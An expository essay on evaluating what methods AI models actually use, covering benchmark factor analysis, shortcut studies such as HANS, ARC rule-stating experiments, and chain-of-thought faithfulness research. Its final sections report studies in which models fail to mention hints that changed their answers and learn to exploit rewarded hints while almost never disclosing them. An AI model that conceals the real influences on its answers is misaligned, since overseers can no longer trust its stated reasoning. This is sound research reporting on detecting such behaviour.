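Suppose there are 1,000 separate skills, and that having one makes a model no more likely to have any other. Each benchmark draws on 800 of them, picked at random, and a model's score is the number of those 800 skills it has. Any two benchmarks then share about 640 skills, so their scores correlate at about 640 ÷ 800 = 0.8. With twelve benchmarks, the first component accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.8) ÷ 12, or 82%, of the variance in scores. Zhu found 79% with twelve real benchmarks. The example includes no general ability, so the first component comes entirely from overlap between the tests. Krakauer traces this objection to Godfrey Thomson, who raised it in 1916 against Charles Spearman's theory of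 general intelligence in people.

Krakauer suggests that the factor would be closer to a real mechanism if it reflected something the models share, such as the transformer architecture. But the analysis uses only differences between models, so it cannot detect a part that every model has to the same degree. If all the models in a study added numbers equally well with the same circuit, the factors would not reflect that circuit. Two models could also get the same factor score by quite different methods.

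Several known causes push all scores up together:

- **Size and computing power.** Within each family of models, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Kearns found that allowing for size lowered the average correlation between his tests from 0.64 to 0.48.
- **Release date.** Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Zhu's main factor tracks release date fairly closely (R² = 0.505), and allowing for date cut its share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty is wide enough to include no drop at all.
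- **Training data.** Krakauer notes that most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers aim at benchmarks they already know.
- **Near-copies.** Many entries on public leaderboards are modified versions of a few base models, as Hardy and colleagues point out, so thousands of rows may hold far fewer independent cases.

None of these is a method of solving problems. A larger model might do better at history because it stores more facts and better at algebra because it has learned a better procedure, and both gains would contribute to the same factor.

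If shared timing were the main cause, the factor should weaken among models of the same period. Krakauer reports such a weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The 64% figure is based on only four models, and Krakauer accepts that it cannot confirm a second factor.

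### Rating the questions as well as the models

The main reply to the complaint is that behavioural evaluation can have as many dimensions as its designers want. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a method called ADeLe, which starts by rating the questions. It uses eighteen written rubrics to describe what a question can demand. As *Scales++* (2025) explains, the language model GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each scale. The scales include logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of natural science, spatial reasoning, and judging what one does and doesn't know. A calculation about a planet's orbit might get a 4 for quantitative reasoning, a 3 for natural science and a 0 for modelling other people's minds.

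These ratings have three uses. First, their averages over a benchmark show what the benchmark demands, which may differ from what it is labelled as testing. Second, researchers combine them with a model's results to build an ability profile. For each scale, they plot how often the model succeeds as the demand rises, and take its ability to be the level at which it succeeds half the time. Third, a separate program learns from past results to predict whether a model will get a new question right, using only that question's ratings.

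Zhou and colleagues tried this on 15 language models and 63 tasks. The predictions were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, according to Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*. That accuracy should be compared with a baseline, because if a model gets 80% of questions right, always predicting success will be right 80% of the time. The ratings also predicted better than programs that worked from the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks, which is a stronger result than the 88% accuracy.

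ADeLe is a good answer to the objection that scores are one-dimensional, and it gives useful forecasts without examining the model's internals. But it doesn't identify the method a model uses, because a rating describes the abilities a question seems to require, and a model may answer it some other way. The faulty addition procedure that checks only five columns for a carry would get a high ability score in quantitative reasoning, because it gets nearly all random sums right. Its ability profile wouldn't help find the sums it gets wrong unless a rubric happened to cover long runs of nines.

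### Damaging a model to profile a benchmark

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to find out which abilities a benchmark draws on by intervening inside the model. They defined ten abilities, among them deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of long-term knowledge, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For every weight θ in the model's MLP layers, they estimated how much the errors on one ability's questions depend on it:

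importance = |(∂L/∂θ) × θ|

where L is the model's loss, a measure of its error on those questions. They set the most important 1.024% of these weights to zero and ran the damaged model on ten ordinary benchmarks. The Ability Impact Score is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that the damage removes:

impact = (score before − score after) ÷ (score before − score from guessing)

A score near 1 means the benchmark depends heavily on the ability, and a negative score means the model did better without those weights.

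In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the study's main model, every benchmark depended on several abilities, and the one in its label was often not the main one. GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, depended most on long-term knowledge and on understanding how things in a passage relate, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. LogiQA, a logic benchmark, depended more on temporal and commonsense reasoning than on deduction. Programming benchmarks drew on the widest range of abilities. Removing some abilities raised accuracy by a point or two on LogiQA and on WinoGrande, the pronoun test.

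These findings depend on whether the deleted weights belong to the named ability, and the study's own figures give reason to doubt that they do. Deleting the "quantitative reasoning" weights lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 77.3% to 74.2% (an impact of 0.04), and the score on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 17.9% to 13.6% (an impact of 0.24). It seems unlikely that answering trivia questions depends on quantitative reasoning six times as much as solving mathematical word problems does. A simpler explanation is that the deletion damaged the model generally, and that recall of obscure facts is more easily disrupted.

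Kim and colleagues asked ten experts to match their questions to abilities, and the experts chose the intended label 92.2% of the time. This supports the questions but not the link from questions to weights. They also compared the profiles of three models with seven or eight billion weights each, and treated a similarity above 0.5 on every benchmark as a sign of agreement. Two lists of ten unrelated random numbers would usually pass that mark too. The main text doesn't report a test that deletes the same number of weights at random, which would show how much of each drop comes from the damage alone.

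## Behavioural experiments that look past the score

A sound method and a good shortcut give the same answer on most benchmark questions. To find out which one a model uses, experimenters work out what each method would answer, choose inputs on which those answers differ, and compare the model's answers with them. Pfungst tested the horse Clever Hans this way by having people ask questions they could not answer themselves.

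### A hundred models with the same score

An early example concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained it further on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. They repeated the training 100 times on the same dataset, MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

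On MNLI pairs held back from training, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. These results gave no reason to prefer one copy over another.

McCoy and colleagues then used a second test, HANS, which targets shortcuts that a model might learn from MNLI. One shortcut, word overlap, is to answer "entails" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This gives the right answer for "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him", but the wrong one for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap subject and object like this, a model that relies on overlap should get 0%, a model that works out who did what to whom should get 100%, and guessing should get 50%.

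The copies ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%, so most of them relied heavily on word overlap. Some had learned something better, but the standard score did not distinguish them. Even the better copies did badly on passive sentences, where no copy got more than 4% right. For example, they took "The senators were helped by the managers" to mean that the senators helped the managers. Many scores also fell between the predictions, so those copies probably followed neither method consistently.

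McCoy and colleagues suspect that many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and that which one a training run reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. The weights of the 100 copies fall into separate basins, which are regions of low error with higher error between them. Sorting the copies by basin gives almost the same two groups as sorting them by their word-overlap scores. The behavioural test had therefore detected a real difference inside the networks without anyone examining their weights.

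### Taking away what a method needs

Experimenters can also remove a piece of information that only one of the rival methods uses. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this with two small models that turn English requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A correct query normally requires the schema, which lists the names of a database's tables and columns. The requests used synonyms of those names. For "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the right query was SELECT website FROM backup, because the table was called "backup" and its column "website".

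One model saw the schema with every training example, and the other never saw a schema at all. Habibi and colleagues tested each model both ways:

| Trained | Tested | Whole query right | Names right |
|---|---|---|---|
| without schemas | without schemas | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| without schemas | with schemas | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| with schemas | without schemas | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| with schemas | with schemas | 94.0% | 99.1% |

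The model that never saw a schema still got 93.5% of the table and column names right. It had presumably learned which synonyms usually go together, for example that "url" nearly always means a column called "website". That association fails on a database where the column is called "link".

Habibi and colleagues conclude that accuracy cannot tell the two models apart, since the gap in names is less than six points. They propose checking the internals instead. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one word of the schema, which is right in the clean prompt and wrong in the corrupted one. If d is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one, the effect of changing the word is

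Δ = d(clean) − d(corrupted)

A model passes on a pair if it satisfies three rules:

- **Sensitivity.** Δ is larger than 0.4 in size, so the model's preference depends on the word in the schema.
- **Recovery.** The researchers copy the activations at that word from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. At least one layer has to restore 90% of Δ.
- **Reuse.** The layer that works most often across all the pairs has to be among those that work for this pair, which would suggest that the model uses the same machinery each time.

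The model trained with schemas passed on 76 pairs and the other on 59. Habibi and colleagues present this gap of 17 points as a success for looking inside, but their own table weakens the case. On whole queries, ordinary accuracy separated the models by 22 points. Withholding the schema separated them further. It cut the first model's accuracy on names by 59 points, whereas adding a schema cost the second model only 10. (Some of each drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt format.)

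A model with no training on schemas passed 59% of the checks for using one, so the rules may partly detect something more general, such as the influence that almost any word in a prompt has on the output. The study is also small. The models have 33 million weights each, every query asks for one column from one table, and with 100 pairs the 95% interval for the 17-point gap runs from roughly 4 to 30. The paper gives the average effect of training on Δ as 1.23 in the text but 0.93 in the table of results. Still, the study shows that one accuracy measure, used in one condition, hid a large difference in method.

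Critics of Centaur, a language model trained on human choices, removed its task instructions and found that its predictions often still matched what people had chosen. One possible explanation is that people have habits that hold across many tasks, such as repeating a choice that has just been rewarded, and a model can learn these from the choices alone. Richardson and colleagues also cite a test in which a slight change in wording altered the task's meaning for people but not for the model, and the model's predictions no longer matched people's choices.

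This should matter a lot to a psychologist who wants to use Centaur to try out new instructions before recruiting participants, though it may not matter to one who wants to forecast choices in a familiar experiment.

It also seems hard to train a model to approach tasks the way people do. Richardson and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on measures of how people go about a task, as well as on what they choose, brought it closer to people on the training tasks but made little difference on new ones.

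### Right grid, wrong rule

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred the model's rule from its answers, but they can also ask the model to state it. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation. The solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 480 of these test grids, organised around sixteen simple concepts such as "inside and outside", and its designers meant the puzzles to be easy for people.

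The team tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to give the finished grid and state the rule behind it in plain English. In the text version of the puzzles, digits from 0 to 9 stand for the colours. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fit the examples, and rules that don't fit the examples.

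In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits every example but depends on digits that the designers assigned arbitrarily, and it produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the rarest values and take the second smallest if there was more than one. This rule also fits the examples, and it gave the right answer.

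With text input and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% that people got right in an earlier study. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure rises to 9% if we leave out the rules that the researchers could not classify, which makes the comparison fairer.

The published breakdown also shows how often each model stated the intended rule over all 480 grids, whether or not its own grid was right:

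| Model and input | Grids right | Intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

On text, o3 produced the right grid more often than Claude, by over 20 points, yet the two stated the intended rule equally often. On images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of a grid from its picture, so a model could find the right rule and still produce the wrong grid. As a measure of how often a model states the intended rule, accuracy was therefore too high for two of the models on text and too low for all three on images.

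These figures have several limitations. The human data contain no rules for incorrect grids, and the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules for correct ones. People saw the puzzles as pictures, so they had no digits to mislead them. Sorting the rules into groups takes judgment, although pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a sample. When the team ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases, so a model may not have one method for a given puzzle.

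A model's stated rule may also not be the one it used. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the stated rule matched the grid the model produced, even when the grid was wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could reach a grid in some other way and still describe it accurately afterwards.

A simpler experiment avoids that problem because it doesn't ask the model for a rule. The team replaced the ten digits with ten symbols such as ! and &, which should make no difference to anyone reasoning about shapes and colours. On the public evaluation puzzles of the original ARC, the change lowered the accuracy of a newer model, GPT-5.2, from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. Beger and colleagues suggest that the model has overfitted to the digits through training on ARC puzzles. It might instead have a different weakness, such as finding rows of punctuation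 harder to read, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Newer models and the same rule used five ways

Newer models get most of the original ARC grids right, so researchers have looked for more demanding signs that a model has learned the rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, reasoned that somebody who has grasped a rule can use it in more than one way. For each of 400 ARC puzzles, they asked models to do five things:

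- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new example
- repair a broken example without changing too much of it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The study covered Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, mostly at low reasoning effort. On the ordinary task, Claude, GPT and Gemini got 84–89% of the grids right. The models passed all five tests on 21–58% of the puzzles, which was 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary accuracy. The ranking also changed. Kimi had the lowest ordinary accuracy, at 63.4% compared with MiniMax's 72.9%, but it passed all five tests on 38.6% of the puzzles, compared with 20.6% for MiniMax.

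Much of the drop comes from requiring the model to pass every test. A model that passes each of five independent tests 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵), even if it understands the rule and makes just occasional slips. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups, so chance plays a considerable part.

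To see how much the variety of tests adds, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. Giving it the five different tests once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when they gave it a single kind of test five times. Varying the tests therefore exposed some failures that repetition missed, but not many more.

The researchers also report that models "frequently contradict their own formalized rule". When a model had written a correct program but then got another test wrong, its answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. A wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct program, so this figure adds little to the fact that the model made a mistake. It does rule out the explanation that the model was faithfully applying its program and the graders were using a different rule.

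The models passed all five tests only 1–8% of the time on 50 new puzzles that they could not have seen in training. This result is more worrying than the one on the ARC puzzles, since those have been public for years. Its main weakness is that nobody measured how well people do. Two or three members of the research team tried each new puzzle, but they only had to produce the ordinary grid.

Another way to check whether a model has found a rule is to have it apply the rule many times. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles for the sixteen ConceptARC concepts, each with ten test grids. They tested eight models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

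If the model had always either found the rule and solved every grid or missed it and solved none, those two percentages would be equal. If it had instead had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. The actual share is between these two values. The model may often find a partial rule that works only for some grids, or it may find the right rule but make mistakes when writing out long grids.

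Mondorf and colleagues have some evidence for partial rules, though from a very different network. They trained a small network, with 18 million weights, from scratch on the three examples that accompany each puzzle, and it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it solved all ten in 58%, more than any of the large models. It evidently struggled with three examples because they were consistent with too many rules. It is less clear whether this also explains the failures of Qwen3.5-27B.

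### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A puzzle rule covers only one puzzle, but a law of physics should carry over to questions of a new kind. Kepler described the paths of the planets, and Newton later explained them with a force between any two bodies,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Someone who only wants to know where Mars will be next month can manage with either account. They differ in what else they allow one to work out, such as how strongly the Sun pulls on Mars.

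In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. The model accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. To test whether it had also learned the mechanics, they devised an inductive bias probe, in which they give a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and observe how it extrapolates to the rest. A few data points are compatible with many patterns, so the model's extrapolation should reflect what it has already learned. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate towards Newton's forces.

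The researchers ran a symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the forces the model predicted, and got a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which tries to explain this failure, notes that it persisted in a transformer about the size of GPT-2 with as many as 20 billion tokens of training data, so a shortage of examples is not an obvious explanation.

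The result is strong evidence, from a case where the underlying law is known, that a model can predict accurately without that law. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose language models, which were trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law when prompted. The probe also tests only the candidate law that the researchers chose. It can show that a model did not extrapolate according to Newton's law, but the researchers still have to find out what the model does instead.

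### Identical pictures from different networks

Sometimes two systems agree on every input anyone plans to use, so no choice of test questions will tell them apart. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues gave an example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a point's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces the image.

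Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the conventional way to reproduce the same pictures, and the two kinds drew nearly identical images. The bred networks tended to have orderly parts, and changing one weight could alter one meaningful feature, such as how far a skull's mouth opens. In the conventionally trained networks, the same information was scattered and tangled, and changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't match any such feature.

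These pairs of networks are weakly equivalent, at least on the grid of points that makes up the picture, and they behave differently only when somebody changes the weights. The difference matters to anyone who wants to modify a network or build on it, but not to someone who only wants the picture.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models also have tangled internals, and that this limits how well they generalise and learn, but their experiment doesn't show this. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from keeping the mouth separate from the eyes, whereas a language model that handles billions of different sentences may well gain from reusing its parts. The BERT copies are closer to the language model case, and their internal differences did affect behaviour in ways the experimenters could see once they found the right sentences.

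### Controls from research on infants and animals

Psychologists who study babies and animals have long had to infer how their subjects solve problems from behaviour, because the subjects cannot explain themselves. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who worked on both of the studies by Beger and colleagues, argues that AI researchers should adopt these psychologists' practices. She made the case in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and in a written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Her most important advice is to be sceptical of one's own hypothesis and to design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.

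Her main example is a dispute about whether babies prefer those who help others. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet show in which a wooden circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. The experimenters had already included controls, including one to check that infants didn't simply prefer upward movement.

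In 2012 another group, led by Damian Scarf, noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scene but not in the hindering scene, so the infants might just have liked bouncing. The group staged the show in three versions, with bouncing after the help, after the hindrance, or after both. The infants preferred the character from the scene with bouncing, and when the circle bounced in both scenes they split evenly.

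J. K. Hamlin, the original study's first author, replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that Scarf's puppets had not made it clear that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

Mitchell tells this story to praise the process, and regrets that AI researchers seldom go through so many rounds. The story also shows how much the process depends on somebody noticing the bounce. The original team had considered rival explanations and tested several, but researchers can't control for an explanation they haven't thought of.

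Some of the same habits have already produced useful results with language models. A 2023 paper reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at analogies between strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to? Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis gave people and several GPT models the same kind of problem with a shuffled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. The new problems require the same reasoning, but knowing the usual alphabet doesn't help, so they distinguish a general skill at analogies from one that depends on the usual order of the letters.

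Developmental psychologists are equally wary of concluding too much from a failure. Babies under about nine months do not search for a hidden toy, and Jean Piaget concluded that they do not know it still exists. Many later researchers thought that the babies do know, but forget the toy or cannot yet coordinate the movements needed to reach it. Mitchell compares this with the models that stated the right rule for a ConceptARC picture and then drew the wrong grid.

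AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists here. They can put the same question to a model a thousand times without tiring it, wipe its memory between trials, and train a hundred copies to see whether a result depends on luck. But a published test can end up in the next model's training data, a problem that hardly arises with babies. A good control may therefore work only once, which is partly why Mondorf and colleagues generated new puzzles.

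With careful controls, behaviour alone can rule out a particular method, and it can show that a model depends on some piece of information or will fail on a certain kind of input. For example, if a copy of BERT gets every subject-object swap wrong, we can tell without studying its weights that it is not working out who did what to whom. It is much harder to show from behaviour which method a model does use, because experiments eliminate only the alternatives that somebody thought to test.

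## Written reasoning as a record of the method

An experimenter who has run out of rival methods to test can ask the solver to describe its steps, as the ConceptARC researchers did when they had models state the rule behind a grid. Psychologists have long done this with people as a form of process tracing, which means collecting evidence about the steps between question and answer. Most leading language models now write out some reasoning before they answer, but that text may not accurately record how they reached the answer. Psychologists found that people's accounts of their own thinking are reliable about some things and badly wrong about others, and some of what they learned also applies to models.

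### What people can report about their own thinking

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out when to trust what people say as they think aloud. In their theory, people can report whatever is in short-term memory, the few items they are attending to. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head may mutter "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two". Those words are good evidence of the procedure, because the partial results pass through short-term memory whether or not the person speaks. People cannot report steps that never get there, such as how they retrieved the fact that four sixes are twenty-four. Ericsson and Simon also warned experimenters not to ask people to explain their thinking, since explaining makes them look for reasons and may change how they work.

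*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants to check whether reporting thoughts during a task changes performance. People who only thought aloud did about as well as people who worked in silence. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than the silent group, so the request to explain had changed the thinking it was meant to record.

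The best-known evidence against self-reports comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another experiment, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, their mother used it, or they liked the box.

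Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked why they made a choice often infer a plausible cause from common beliefs about causes, as an onlooker would. Ericsson and Simon answered that these experimenters had asked participants afterwards about causes that had never been in their short-term memory. If so, the two sets of findings are compatible, because people can report intermediate results they attend to but are poor at reporting influences they didn't notice.

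A language model writes its reasoning before its answer, and that text becomes part of the input to everything it writes next. The reasoning therefore works more like the written steps of a long division than like a person's thinking aloud, which is a by-product of thought. It can still leave out things that affect the answer, because activations can also carry an influence from the question to the answer without it appearing in the text. Models also learned to write reasoning partly from human explanations, so they may supply a plausible cause much as Nisbett and Wilson's students did. Experimenters can change a model's written reasoning partway through and run the model again, which psychologists cannot do with people.

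### Readable, used and true

A model's written reasoning can have three distinct properties. A person may be able to follow it. The answer may depend on it, so that different text would have led to a different answer. And it may give the true reasons for the answer, which is what researchers usually mean by faithfulness.

Suppose someone asks a model whether 391, which is 17 × 23, is prime. The model might remember that it isn't and then write out a trial division. Anyone could read that text, but the answer would be the same without it, and it doesn't give the real reason for the answer. The model might instead write a row of dots and get the answer right only because the dots gave it more tokens to compute over. The answer then depends on the dots, though they have no readable content and give no reasons. Or the model might recall the factors at once and record them in a shorthand that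 only it can use. That note gives the real reason, but no person can read it and the answer doesn't depend on it.

A reader is most likely to misjudge how a model reached its answer when the written reasoning is readable and the answer depends on it. Suppose a person asks whether 391 is prime and adds, "I'm fairly sure it's prime." The model writes that 391 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 or 19 and must therefore be prime. Each of those checks is correct, but 391 is divisible by 17, so including 17 would reverse the answer. If the model skipped 17 because of the person's remark, the text omits the most important reason for the answer.

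### Planting a reason

To test whether a model's written reasoning gives the true reasons for its answer, experimenters need to know one of those reasons in advance, so they plant one. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Nisbett and Wilson used the same method with stockings, where the position of the stockings served as the hint.

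In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude prompts containing hints, then checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. One hint was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. Another was a remark that the user thought a certain option was correct. Across 13 reasoning tasks, hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint.

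The model's explanations changed with its answer. One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without a hint, the model answered that it was plausible and wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. When the examples favoured the other option, it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf.

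Those models wrote short explanations because they were prompted to. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write at length before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two of these models six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

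A model's answers vary from run to run, so some would have changed to the hinted option even without the hint. Chen and colleagues corrected for this. To illustrate such a correction, suppose that 30 of 100 answers change to the hinted option after a hint is added, and 10 change to the two remaining options. That averages 5 per remaining option, so about 5 of the 30 probably changed by chance too. If 10 of the 30 explanations mention the hint, the rate of acknowledgement is closer to 10 in 25 than to 10 in 30.

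Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Further reinforcement learning raised Claude's rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on another. In six other training environments, following a planted hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. Models trained in them learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

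These rates are low, but a hint is unusually easy to leave out, because a model can use "the answer is C" in a single step without writing anything down.

### Editing the text and reversing the question

Experimenters can test more directly whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, because they can edit the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, edited it in several ways in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They let a model write its reasoning, then cut the text off after some number of sentences and made the model answer at once. They also replaced a sentence with one containing a mistake and let the model continue from there.

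How much the model's answers depended on its written reasoning varied widely by task. On three of eight benchmarks, including two sets of school science questions, the model gave the same answer more than 90% of the time without any of its reasoning. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer over 60% of the time. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no improvement over answering immediately, so the extra tokens alone did not help. On most of the tasks, the largest model's answers depended less on its written reasoning than those of a model with 13 billion parameters.

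In this last result, the larger model may just have needed less help from its written reasoning, which would not make it less honest. A person who knows that seven eights are fifty-six can still explain it to a child, and would give the same answer without the explanation. The test with planted mistakes is also ambiguous, because an unchanged answer could mean that the model ignored the text, or that it noticed the mistake and corrected it.

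Hints and edits both interfere with the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) examined how often reasoning goes wrong without interference, using pairs of reversed questions. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether one film came out before another, it should answer "no" when the films are swapped. The team gave models thousands of such pairs and looked for those where a model repeatedly gave the same answer to both versions. In those cases, the model cannot have been reporting remembered dates both times. Sometimes it changed a fact between the two versions, and sometimes it changed the standard of comparison.

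| Model | Pairs with contradictory justifications |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in Arcuschin and colleagues' test, with a fault in one pair in 2,500, yet it failed to acknowledge three hints out of four in Chen and colleagues' test. The two figures measure different things. Chen and colleagues measured how often the written reasoning left out a known influence that had changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their pairs, including the great majority where the model presumably knew the facts and nothing biased it towards "yes". Their figure also misses any hidden influence that acts consistently. For example, a model that always favoured the more famous film would pass,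 because it would give opposite answers to the two versions of the question.

The table is somewhat reassuring about how often ordinary answers come with contradictory reasons. The hints are more relevant to whether a particular influence affected an answer, because reasoning that doesn't mention an influence is weak evidence that it played no part.

### Traces that mean nothing

All these tests assume that the written steps mean what they appear to mean. Subbarao Kambhampati, Kaya Stechly and others at Arizona State University doubt this, and argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that calling the text "thinking" encourages false confidence. In their main experiment, reported in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record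 of how the standard search algorithm A* solved it, and the finished path. The record followed strict rules, so a program could check whether every step the model wrote was valid, which nobody can do reliably with English.

Models trained with the search records found more correct paths than models trained on the paths alone. But the models trained with records often wrote an invalid search record and then gave a correct path. The team then trained another model on mazes paired with the search records of different mazes, so the steps had nothing to do with the problem. This model did about as well as the one trained with correct records, and better on some mazes of an unfamiliar kind.

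The experiment shows that writing steps can improve a model's answers even when the steps don't describe how it reached them, contrary to a common assumption. It doesn't show how often this happens in large language models. Stechly and colleagues used small networks that did one task in one format, and such a network may learn to use the search record only as space for computation. A general-purpose model has to carry partial results through thousands of different problems, and writing them down in a meaningful form is an obvious way to do that.

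In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that tokens can give a model room for extra computation without recording any reasoning. They trained a small transformer to tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in a modified arithmetic. It succeeded when it could print a string of dots before answering, but failed on the same lists when it had to answer immediately. It needed special training to use the dots, which is consistent with Lanham and colleagues' finding that dots did not help an ordinary language model.

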